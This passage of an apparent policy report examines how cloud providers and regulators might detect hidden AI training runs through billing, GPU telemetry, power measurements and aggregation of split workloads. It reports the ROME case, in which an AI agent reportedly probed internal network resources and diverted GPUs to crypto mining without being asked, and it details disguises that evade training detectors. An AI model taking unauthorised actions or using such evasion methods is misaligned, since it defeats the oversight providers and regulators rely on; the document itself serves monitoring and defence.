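Skill at catching miners also may not carry over to catching undisclosed training. When an account is hijacked for mining, the provider and the victim both want it to stop, and the victim may complain about the bill. A customer that hides a training run pays for it and has no reason to complain. The contract terms also differ. Microsoft has banned mining without its consent since December 2022, following similar bans by Google, Amazon and Oracle (Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly bans crypto mining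 on its cloud services*), so a provider that recognises unapproved mining can act on that alone. Training is an ordinary use of rented GPUs, so a provider that recognised it would still need to know whether the customer had broken a rule.

### The alert from ROME's training servers

In one recent case, a cloud security system raised an alert about servers that were training an AI model called ROME. ROME is an agent, a model that can use software tools and run code to complete a task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment and mined crypto without permission* reported that researchers at a lab associated with Alibaba developed it.

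*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs.

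The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system measurements and records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team concluded that the agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining during reinforcement learning, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. This is the developers' own account of their model, and they don't say how much GPU time the mining used.

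The first warning came from network security, not billing. The team had already obtained the GPUs, so mining on them wouldn't necessarily have added GPU-hours to the bill. The mining would have slowed the training and raised the cost of finishing it, but a cost-anomaly tool might have had nothing to flag.

The firewall also reacted to the forbidden traffic, not to the training. A training run that stayed within the network rules could have continued without an alert. To identify the cause, the researchers had to combine the provider's alerts with records that only they had.

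None of these incidents involved a provider finding an undisclosed training run from billing data alone, and the three providers' guides to their cost tools don't describe such a case. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could recognise large-scale training, but this was untested. A provider might have found a hidden run and kept quiet to protect a customer's confidentiality, but the method has no public track record from which to judge how often it would succeed.

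### How a bill becomes opaque

A change in GPU use may not appear clearly on the bill. Reservations turn varying use into a fixed charge. Leases of whole machines have the same effect, because the invoice lists only the number of servers and the months leased, not the jobs that ran on them. If the lease is also "bare metal", the provider may not have its own software on the servers to record those jobs.

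Credits and private discounts reduce what a customer pays without reducing how much computing it uses. Some Google customers with custom contracts earn promotional credits when they spend agreed amounts, and Google automatically applies the credits as payment. A customer that used $10 million of computing and had $2 million in credits would pay $8 million. Google would see the full $10 million of use, but a bank would see only the $8 million payment.

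Resellers can hide a spike by combining it with other customers' spending. Suppose a reseller buys capacity for 25 customers like the first one in the invented example, each averaging $40,000 a day with a standard deviation of $4,000. If their spending varies independently, the combined bill averages $1 million a day with a standard deviation of only $20,000, because many of the fluctuations cancel out. A $50,000 jump by one customer is 12.5 standard deviations on that customer's own bill but only 2.5 on the combined bill, so a detector with a threshold of three standard deviations would miss it on the reseller's bill.

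The cost tools have gaps in the same places. Google offers anomaly detection for resellers' accounts only if they turn on cost visibility for individual projects, and resellers have to switch to each subaccount to see its anomalies. The AWS tool isn't available to accounts that have transferred their billing to another organisation, and it leaves out products that other companies sell through the AWS Marketplace. These include some AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, such as Anthropic's Claude, which appears on the bill under Anthropic's name. Azure customers who buy through a Microsoft partner may need an administrator to turn on a policy before they can see their charges or receive alerts.

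A common billing format would remove some of this confusion. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is an open standard for structuring cost and usage data the same way across providers. "FinOps" is the industry's name for managing cloud costs. In June 2026, Google Cloud began previewing billing exports in this format, with columns up to version 1.2 of the standard.

With data in one format, an investigator could compare bills from several providers and add up one customer's computing without first working out what each company meant by a charge, a discount or a unit of usage. The format would help only with providers that adopted it and bills that the investigator had permission to see. The bills would also lack information that the provider never had, such as the purpose of a job or the name of a reseller's customer.

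## Telling training from other work by GPU measurements

A contract can show that a customer has enough GPUs for a very large training run, but not what the customer does with them. Hardware measurements could provide some of that information. Workload classification means inferring the type of job from these measurements, without reading the customer's code or data. Most of the evidence on how well it works dates from 2026 and comes from single GPUs or servers with up to eight GPUs.

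### Why training leaves a pattern

The load on a GPU changes during each training step. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy and its power draw high. Updating the parameters takes much less arithmetic, and the chip spends most of that time moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly drops. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current supplied to a GPU and found that the parameter update did more than any other phase to make training recognisable.

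On a cluster, the GPUs also have to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. Computation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the GPUs communicate. Because every GPU waits for the slowest one, their power draw rises and falls together.

Inference has no backward pass and no parameter update. A chatbot's server first processes the user's prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill is heavy on arithmetic, like the forward pass in training, while memory speed limits decoding. The server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so its load varies without a fixed rhythm.

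The backward pass also triples the computation per token. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari argue that a developer can spread out or reduce this extra work but can't remove it without stopping the model from learning. They also cite data from Microsoft's Azure data centres, where inference used less power than training.

Total energy helps identify training only if the observer knows how many tokens the GPU processed, since a busy inference server can do as much computation as a training job. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic isn't enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them had a balance within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the measurements over time.

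### Nine counters read once a second

Nvidia GPUs report basic measurements through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data went in and out over the chip's link to the rest of the server. Reading these measurements once a second doesn't noticeably slow a job. An earlier method that used more detailed counters made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which no commercial provider could accept.

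Earlier work, including the 2022 MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge, showed that GPU measurements could distinguish machine learning from other computing when nobody disguised the jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. Almost half of the training runs, 421, were attempts to make training look like something else.

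The classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements and then voted on the answer. Its input was 166 statistics for each 30-second window, such as the average and spread of each counter, how regularly the power rose and fell, and how quickly the job filled the memory at the start. In the version designed for real use, one forest decides whether the job is machine learning, and another then decides whether it is training. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory use so that it doesn't just memorise the levels typical of certain models or chips.

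For the main test, they split the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows labelled correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows labelled as training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows wrongly labelled as training |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of "training" labels that were correct |

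Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy, so a provider wouldn't have to wait long for an answer. It should expect lower precision, though, because training made up 62% of the runs in this collection, and where training is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags.

Rahman and Tajdari introduce the 98.2% figure as a baseline without disguised jobs, but it must include many of them, because the test covered 1,396 runs and only 983 of all the runs were undisguised. The classifier had usually learned from other runs that used the same disguise. On undisguised jobs alone, they report 100% accuracy when its training data included the same GPU model.

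A provider that buys a new type of GPU may not need to retrain its classifier. When the study's classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99% whichever model was left out. Accuracy was lower when the classifier was trained on only one GPU model. It still exceeded 90% when both the training and test GPUs were data-centre chips, but classifiers trained on a laptop or desktop card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. This weakness matters less in practice for a large provider, which has many kinds of GPU to train on. A bigger limitation is that the study tested only Nvidia chips, and some developers rent Google's or Amazon's own AI chips instead.

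### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both a monitor and a customer trying to evade it. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises, tested them on the existing classifier, and then trained a new classifier on the results. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs did badly, detecting anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the family of disguises. When its training data included a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A real provider might face a disguise its classifier had never seen, so the more useful test was to leave one family out of the training data and check whether the classifier still detected it.

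| Disguises left out of the training data | Average detection |
|---|---|
| All 20 families | 92.2% |
| The 18 designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| The 4 of those 18 that used several GPUs | 99.6–100% each |
| The 2 designed with access to the classifier | 87.4% and 42.6% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 43–87% for the most challenging disguised workloads. This range covers only the last row, where the attacker could examine an earlier version of the classifier for weaknesses. Three other families also fell below 90%, at 59%, 80% and 87%, although their designers had no inside knowledge. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the average across all 20 families, but that figure is the accuracy over the whole collection of jobs. The average across disguises is 92.2%.

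An average across families overstates how well the classifier would detect a run that a developer wanted to hide, because the developer would choose the disguise that worked best. But disguises slow training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that four of their own reduced training speed by 28–69%. At the upper end, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that would normally take about 7 million H100-hours would take about 23 million. The provider would bill for all of them, so a disguise that made training harder to recognise could also make the customer's GPU use more noticeable.

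Rahman and Tajdari built their disguises with standard machine-learning software. They didn't test an attacker who writes custom low-level code for the GPU. A developer able to train a leading model would probably employ people who can write such code.

### Measuring the power supply from outside

GPU counters don't measure activity in the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's total power draw during 49 jobs. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU's own reading. Some of the disguised jobs raised the difference to 180–230 watts by making the main processor work harder.

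An outside measurement also doesn't depend on software that the customer or data centre operator might control. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around an H200's power cables and measured the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 other types of job, for a total of 930 five-second traces.

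The classifier, again a two-stage random forest, sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Labelling every trace as training would have scored 55%. With about 256 times fewer measurements per second from the probe, accuracy was still about 95%, so much cheaper equipment might be enough.

They then recorded 680 more traces of training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the training data. The classifier detected at least 99% of the traces for three disguises, but 48–88% for the fourth, diluted low-rank adaptation. This disguise mixes a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of training that changes only a small set of parameters. A similar disguise also produced the worst result for Rahman and Tajdari, who used different equipment.

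Adding a check for the brief drop in power during a parameter update raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the check so that it caused no false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they set it using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it added some false alarms.

A classifier needs examples of training, and ideally of disguised training, but the detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) needs only recordings of work the operator has declared. It flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings.

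The experiment used a similar probe on one H200 and a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways that it had no examples of. Kimpson then ran the detector continuously over a day of recordings with short episodes of training hidden among the inference. It detected all 188 episodes, typically about three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

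That false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the GPU was idle for most of those hours and ran inference for only about 28 minutes. The detector raised no alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six false alarms per hour of inference.

An alarm from this detector means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. When the GPU ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The detector would suit a facility that had agreed to run a short list of approved jobs, but it would suit an ordinary cloud much less well, because customers there start new jobs all the time and would have to declare each one.

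The method also requires complete and honest recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector raised an alarm almost constantly while the GPU was idle, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. Training during the recordings was more dangerous, because the detector could then accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run some known training to check that the detector still responds. They should also record on several days, because a detector whose reference came from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary decoding from other days.

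### From one server to a whole data centre

The measured tests used at most eight GPUs, far fewer than Upstage or Meta used. There are physical reasons to expect large runs to be easier to recognise. Kimpson and colleagues note that the combined swing of N chips grows in proportion to N when they fluctuate in step, but only in proportion to √N when they fluctuate independently, because independent fluctuations partly cancel out. With 10,000 GPUs, synchronised training would produce a swing 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with 100 times for independent fluctuations of the same size.

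A single GPU also lacks the clearest part of the signal, because it has no other GPUs to wait for. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, compared with the 30% drop they expect on a cluster. The four multi-GPU disguises in the telemetry study were among the easiest to detect, which also suggests that the signal is clearer with several GPUs. But those GPUs shared a single server, while a large run sends its traffic over a network between servers, which behaves differently.

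To study a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the readings of a single power meter at its entrance. They searched the readings for a pattern that repeats 0.3 to 1.7 times per second, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In a real training run, the frequency drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the method has to track these changes.

The software cuts the meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much. The score of a path is:

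V = (ΣL − ΣJ) / N

Here N is the number of frames. L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its frame. J is the number of frequency steps the path moves from one frame to the next, so every jump lowers the score. If the best path scores above a set threshold, the software reports training. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

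With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings, the method detected 96–100% of those containing undisguised training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

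A data-centre landlord could learn more from such a meter than from an ordinary electricity meter. But it would show only a rhythm, not its cause, and other regular jobs can also set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw, which operators may install to protect the electricity grid, could also hide the rhythm.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of obscuring the rhythm, and only one made detection much harder. At its most effective, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of such runs and falsely flagged about 0.1% of honest ones. Watching for longer wouldn't necessarily catch the rest, because for most of them the evidence didn't build up over time. In a small experiment with real training, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

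The data-centre results are all simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference power themselves and didn't check it against real recordings. They also assumed that the GPUs synchronise at every step. Training methods that synchronise less often would need separate tests.

Recognising a training run is easier than measuring its size from its power draw. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from A100 measurements that, in the worst case, a power reading alone couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A provider would do better to estimate a run's size from its records of GPU-hours.

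### Who has to be trusted

In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider can read the GPU counters directly. The customer can't alter the readings, so it has to change the job to hide training. In a bare-metal rental, the customer could falsify the counters, and an AI company that owns its data centre could give a regulator false readings. The accuracy figures for the counters apply only when the readings are genuine.

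*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hardest case, in which neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. An outside party sends puzzles to the GPU and times the answers. Some of the puzzles use the same arithmetic units as AI models, so a GPU already running a model takes longer to solve them.

Another puzzle tests the GPU's memory. The outside party stores a large block of random data on the GPU and later, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives late. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, long enough to detect over a network.

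These tests show whether a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues tried them only alongside inference, and didn't set detection thresholds or measure error rates. The method could still be useful for checking a customer's claim that its reserved GPUs are idle, which the bill can't show. However, continuous puzzles slow down the customer's own work, and a 60-gigabyte block takes up three-quarters of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100.

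| Signal | Who takes the reading | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU counters | Provider | The server's software and the GPU's own reports |
| Probe on a GPU's power supply | Auditor with physical access | The probe and its installation |
| Comparison with declared work | Auditor with physical access | The probe and the recordings of declared work |
| Data-centre power meter | Auditor or landlord | The meter and the wiring between it and the chips |
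| Timed puzzles | Outside party over a network | Neither the server nor the GPU, but the expected timings must be right |

Signals that require less trust in the operator tend to need more access or reveal less about the job. The counters are the obvious starting point for a cloud provider monitoring its own customers, because the provider already has the necessary access. A probe on every GPU makes more sense for an international inspector who has reason to distrust the data centre's owner.

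### Ordinary commercial work

A commercial cloud runs a much wider mix of jobs than any of these experiments covered. Rahman and Tajdari list several they left out, including inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics. Gargiulo and Kulp's only example of inference was prefill, so none of the models in their recordings generated text.

Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from the earlier probe study using its published traces, then tested them on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The first, fitted to disguised training as well as ordinary jobs, caught all three runs in which training shared a GPU with inference, but it also labelled every window of prefill as training. The second, fitted only to ordinary jobs, mislabelled 2.4% of the prefill windows but completely missed one of the three runs.

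The comparison was not entirely fair, because the recording equipment differed and the rebuilt system reached only 91% accuracy on the original traces, compared with the published 97%. Still, a provider that bought a classifier from someone else would also be using it on different equipment and jobs. Mistaking prefill for training could be a serious problem, because AI services sometimes dedicate whole groups of servers to prefill. Kimpson and colleagues warn that the power use of such groups, and of large batches of offline inference, may also have a rhythm like that of training when measured at a data centre's power meter.

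Even a correct label would often be of little interest, because many cloud customers train or fine-tune small models and have no duty to disclose it. The classifier labels a student's project on one GPU the same way as a run on 10,000. A provider could avoid most of these irrelevant labels by checking only customers that have enough GPUs to reach a reporting threshold.

### When much of the training is inference

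Reinforcement learning complicates the distinction these classifiers make between training and other work, because a single run includes both. The model generates attempts, which is inference, and then learns from their scores, which is training in the usual sense. The two parts load the GPU differently.

When a model learns from its own attempts, much of the training run could look like inference. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as learning from it. Suppose, for illustration, that generation achieves 5% utilisation and learning achieves 40%. Generation would then take roughly 73% of the GPU time if the developer trains on every attempt, and roughly 96% if it generates ten attempts for each one it trains on.

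| Attempts generated for each one used in learning | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 73% |
| 10 | 77% | 96% |

In the second case, a perfect classifier would label 96% of the GPU time as inference. A provider that took a few 30-second samples could easily see only inference. If the developer ran inference and training steps on separate GPUs, most of the GPUs would never run a training step, and their counters might look like those of a chatbot service.

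A provider that monitored all the customer's GPUs together would have a better chance of detecting reinforcement learning. It might see a smaller group of GPUs training and regularly sending updated parameters to the rest, which ran inference. None of these studies included reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether a classifier could recognise that pattern reliably.

The label also affects the compute estimate. If the European Commission's rule on generated training data applied to the attempts in the second row of the table, a provider that counted only the work labelled as training would include 23% of the total compute.

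## Adding up workloads split across accounts and providers

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers try to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, which is called structuring and is a crime even if the money was earned legally. To counter this, banks add up the cash that one person pays in on the same day and compare the total with the limit.

Compute structuring applies the same idea to AI training. A developer splits or alters its workloads so that none of them triggers a rule. It might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time in different places, or disguise them as other work. Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* argues that controls on rented computing can target the most intensive uses. A threshold of this kind spares smaller customers, but it also gives a large customer a reason to look like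 several small ones.

A workload classifier can't solve this problem alone, because it labels one machine or one job at a time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes two algorithms for reassembling split workloads. One sorts individual jobs, and the other adds up each customer's jobs. The paper supports the algorithms with reasoning but doesn't test them on real or simulated cloud records, so it gives no error rates.

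### Sorting individual jobs

If a customer declares that a job is training, the sorting algorithm classifies it as training without verifying the declaration. Otherwise, the provider compares the job with three thresholds. The adding algorithm uses a fourth threshold.

| Symbol | What the provider measures | How to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total operations the rented chips could perform during the job | 10²⁴ for a single job, if the legal threshold is 10²⁶ |
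| R | Operations per second | Low enough that a leading model would take at least three to four years to train |
| B | Bandwidth between servers | In line with the fastest current GPU connections |
| D | Data exchanged between jobs that run at the same time | Model size times number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

A job that reaches C, R and B counts as "training". A job that reaches one or two of them is "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is "non-training".

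The method is deliberately crude, because Seferis and Fist would rather have a provider inspect some innocent customers than miss a large run. It also doesn't depend on recognising a pattern in a chip's power draw or memory use. They argue that a customer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, which can't lower its numbers. That argument is convincing for total compute and speed but less so for bandwidth, because they also cite training methods that reduce communication about 500-fold.

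The compute threshold for a single job, C, has to be well below the legal threshold. If both were 10²⁶ FLOP, each part of a split run could fall below C, and the adding algorithm might have no jobs to add up. With C at 10²⁴, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need more than 100 parts for each to fall below C, and any part that reached R or B would still count as potentially training. R and B don't need to be lowered in the same way, because speed and bandwidth don't accumulate across jobs.

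The lower threshold also brings in much smaller customers. The algorithm counts what the chips could do at full speed, so 130 H100s running for 90 days are enough to reach 10²⁴. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, that costs about $770,000.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

The adding algorithm starts with the jobs that might be training. It adds up the compute of jobs that run one after another, adds jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than D of data, and then checks combinations of both kinds. The provider flags the customer for inspection if the combined compute reaches C, which at this stage is the legal threshold, or if the combined speed reaches R.

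Suppose a customer runs twelve successive jobs of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Every job is nine times the single-job threshold, so the provider flags it as possible training, but each is less than a tenth of the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Jobs so far | Combined compute | Reaches 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 6 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 11 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 12 | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

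The algorithm includes jobs that the customer has submitted but not started, so the provider could flag the customer before the twelfth job runs. But the published version lists only current and future jobs, so a provider would have to keep finished jobs on the list for this sum to work.

The speed test would probably catch this customer much earlier. Seferis and Fist don't give a figure for R, but 10²⁶ operations spread over three years come to about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ per second. If each of the twelve jobs took 30 days, the customer would exceed three times that speed during the first job.

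A customer could stay below R by training for more than three years. Seferis and Fist accept this because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. They assume that developers won't spend more than about 18 months on a run, and that most runs take around 100 days. Rahman uses a formula that supports their reasoning:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the longest training time that makes sense, in years. The three terms are the annual growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of computing per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending on AI. If these rates are high, a developer that starts later can overtake a long run by using better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a strict international agreement that slowed all three, Rahman estimates that T would be about two years, still less than three.

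Jobs that run at the same time are harder to connect. In ordinary training, GPUs working on separate batches of data exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one update is 800 gigabytes, and 100,000 updates total 80 million gigabytes. If the provider set D at a thousandth of that total, traffic would still be twice D after a 500-fold reduction in communication. Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to happen at regular intervals, which would help a provider recognise them.

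A training job that exchanges data with systems outside its cluster is not necessarily suspicious, because some developers now train across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and they expect power shortages to push more developers to do the same. Heavy traffic between sites can therefore show that two jobs belong together, but not that the customer is hiding anything.

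### Who would be flagged

The algorithm adds up successive jobs without requiring evidence that they are connected. Twelve months of running a chatbot could add up to the same total as twelve parts of one training run, and the provider would flag both customers. As with a bill, the total is only an upper limit on the compute used. If the twelve jobs in the example ran at 40% utilisation, the customer would have used 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the legal threshold.

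The speed test covers even more customers. About 1,070 H100s have a combined peak speed equal to R. At $2.74 an hour each, they cost around $26 million a year, so a provider would flag any customer with a bill that size if the customer ran the chips at the same time in a single job or on connected work.

The 480 B200s in the servers Upstage used to train Solar Open have a combined peak of 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, just above R. Over 55 days, they could have performed at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, a twentieth of the legal threshold. The algorithm would still have flagged Upstage, which later published details of its cluster.

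Seferis and Fist argue that unnecessary inspections wouldn't cost much because very few companies can afford to train a leading model. Few companies can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, but Seferis and Fist's thresholds also flag many that can't. A provider could raise R to reduce the number of flags, but a developer could then finish a split run sooner without triggering the speed test.

Whether the inspections are worthwhile also depends on how often customers split their runs. CSET's *Response to October 17 2023 AC S IFR Request for Public Comment* similarly told BIS that the case for new controls on Chinese customers' use of foreign clouds depended on the size of the problem as well as the costs and benefits. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely developers are to attempt compute structuring.

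### Fewer than ten providers

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model. They say the exact number isn't important, but a small number would make it much easier to share records.

The growth of neoclouds makes this assumption doubtful. At least nine companies rent out GPUs, not counting Chinese providers or resellers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, IREN and SpaceX. Some of the nine might not have enough spare capacity for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

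But a provider too small to host the whole run could still host part of it. One of the twelve jobs in the example would take about 2,900 H100s for 90 days, and more companies can supply that many GPUs than can supply 32,500. To detect structuring, a regulator would need records from every provider that could host a substantial part of the run, not just from the assumed fewer than ten that could host all of it.

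New providers also complicate any system in which companies exchange records directly. Ten providers would need 45 arrangements for each to share with every other, and 50 would need 1,225. If all 50 reported to one central body instead, they would need only 50. Reporting to a central body would also keep providers from seeing their competitors' largest customers.

### Sharing records

Without shared records, each provider can add up only the jobs on its own machines. If the twelve jobs were divided equally among four providers, each would see 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over a quarter of the legal threshold. Egan and Heim proposed that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A warning at 25% would alert all four providers, but none would know that the others had been alerted too.

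*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty in checking customers. Seferis and Fist consider the technical part easy because there are few providers and they already collect the information. They expect the political part to be harder because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest providers might start sharing this information voluntarily before governments require it.

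They also propose replacing customers' legal names with identifiers to protect privacy. This would work only if every provider used the same identifier for the same company. If each provider invented its own, the central body would receive four totals of 2.7 × 10²⁵ and could not tell that they came from the same company.

The US Constitution may limit what the government can require providers to share. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that requiring providers to report objective measurements, such as the processing power used and the length of a training run, is probably permissible. Forcing a provider to open encrypted customer data could be an unconstitutional search, and requiring it to make subjective assessments raises free-speech concerns. The proposed thresholds fit these limits well because a provider can compare a job with C, R, B and D without reading the customer's code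 or giving an opinion on what the model might do.

US law already includes one form of aggregation. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send certain advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and covers access through intermediaries.

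Like R, the rule measures capacity rather than total compute used over time, so dividing a run into successive jobs makes no difference. Dividing the work between sites could still make a violation harder to notice, because someone has to know that the sites are linked.

### One customer under several names

The algorithm for adding up workloads starts with the customer's identity. Seferis and Fist assume that providers can determine this from their account records, but those records may show who opened an account without showing who owns the company behind it.

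If one developer used four shell companies, a single provider could see four customers with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Sharing records wouldn't help, because even a complete central register would list the four companies separately. The provider would have to find their common owner by checking who owns each company, not by measuring their computing more precisely.

Resellers cause the opposite error. If a reseller's 25 customers each used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the reseller's account would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, although each customer used only 4% of that.

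Traffic between accounts could provide some evidence that doesn't depend on names. If two supposedly unrelated customers constantly exchanged large amounts of data while both ran jobs that looked like training, a provider would have good reason to ask whether they were connected. The published algorithm examines one customer at a time, so it would need to be extended to compare them. This would work better for jobs that run at the same time than for successive ones, which don't need constant contact. Companies also exchange data for ordinary commercial reasons, so the provider would still have to check who owned each company.

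### Beyond a FLOP threshold

In June 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, published a game theory study of the problem, which found that FLOP thresholds alone were insufficient. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study showed that a training run could in theory be presented as many separate small jobs. RAND also suggested looking at the proportion of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

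AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the proportion of these operations in a workload could help distinguish AI from other computing. This proportion would be less useful for separating training from inference, because both rely on matrix multiplication.

RAND treated customer checks as separate from compute thresholds, since the checks depend on information about who the user is and what they intend to do. If providers checked only customers above the reporting threshold, they would miss those who had split their work to stay below it. Checks meant to detect this kind of structuring therefore have to start at a lower level, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP that Seferis and Fist use for individual jobs.

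### Training over slow connections

Seferis and Fist identify one case in which their algorithms fail, when the separate parts of a training run hardly communicate. They thought such training was unlikely to work for leading models because researchers had tried it only on a much smaller scale. If that changed, they thought providers might need chips that could prove what they had been used for.

Later work is less reassuring. Kryś and colleagues concluded in 2025 that training methods designed for slow connections had made it significantly more feasible to split a training run between providers, and that customer checks and workload monitoring weren't developing fast enough. They recommended combining both with mechanisms on the chips. In 2026, Rahman concluded that training spread over many small sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. He recommended a chip registry,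 registration of clusters by memory as well as speed, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and financial audits.

Rahman based this conclusion on a simulation. The largest published run with these methods used about a hundredth of the compute he expects to be feasible, so his figures for the biggest runs are uncertain. Kryś and colleagues also left open whether the methods could keep up with training in a single large cluster.

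When a company coordinates training at several sites, a provider or regulator can at least try to trace the accounts to one organisation. In a community project where many people contribute GPUs and nobody is in charge, there may be no single customer whose jobs could be added up.

Because training over slow connections is less efficient, a developer also has to buy more hardware. Rahman argues that private companies would struggle to hide purchases on that scale from financial investigators, who already look for payments split to avoid reporting requirements. Investigators could add up a company's spending across all its suppliers, even if no single supplier had noticed anything unusual.

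## Finding the real customer behind a GPU lease

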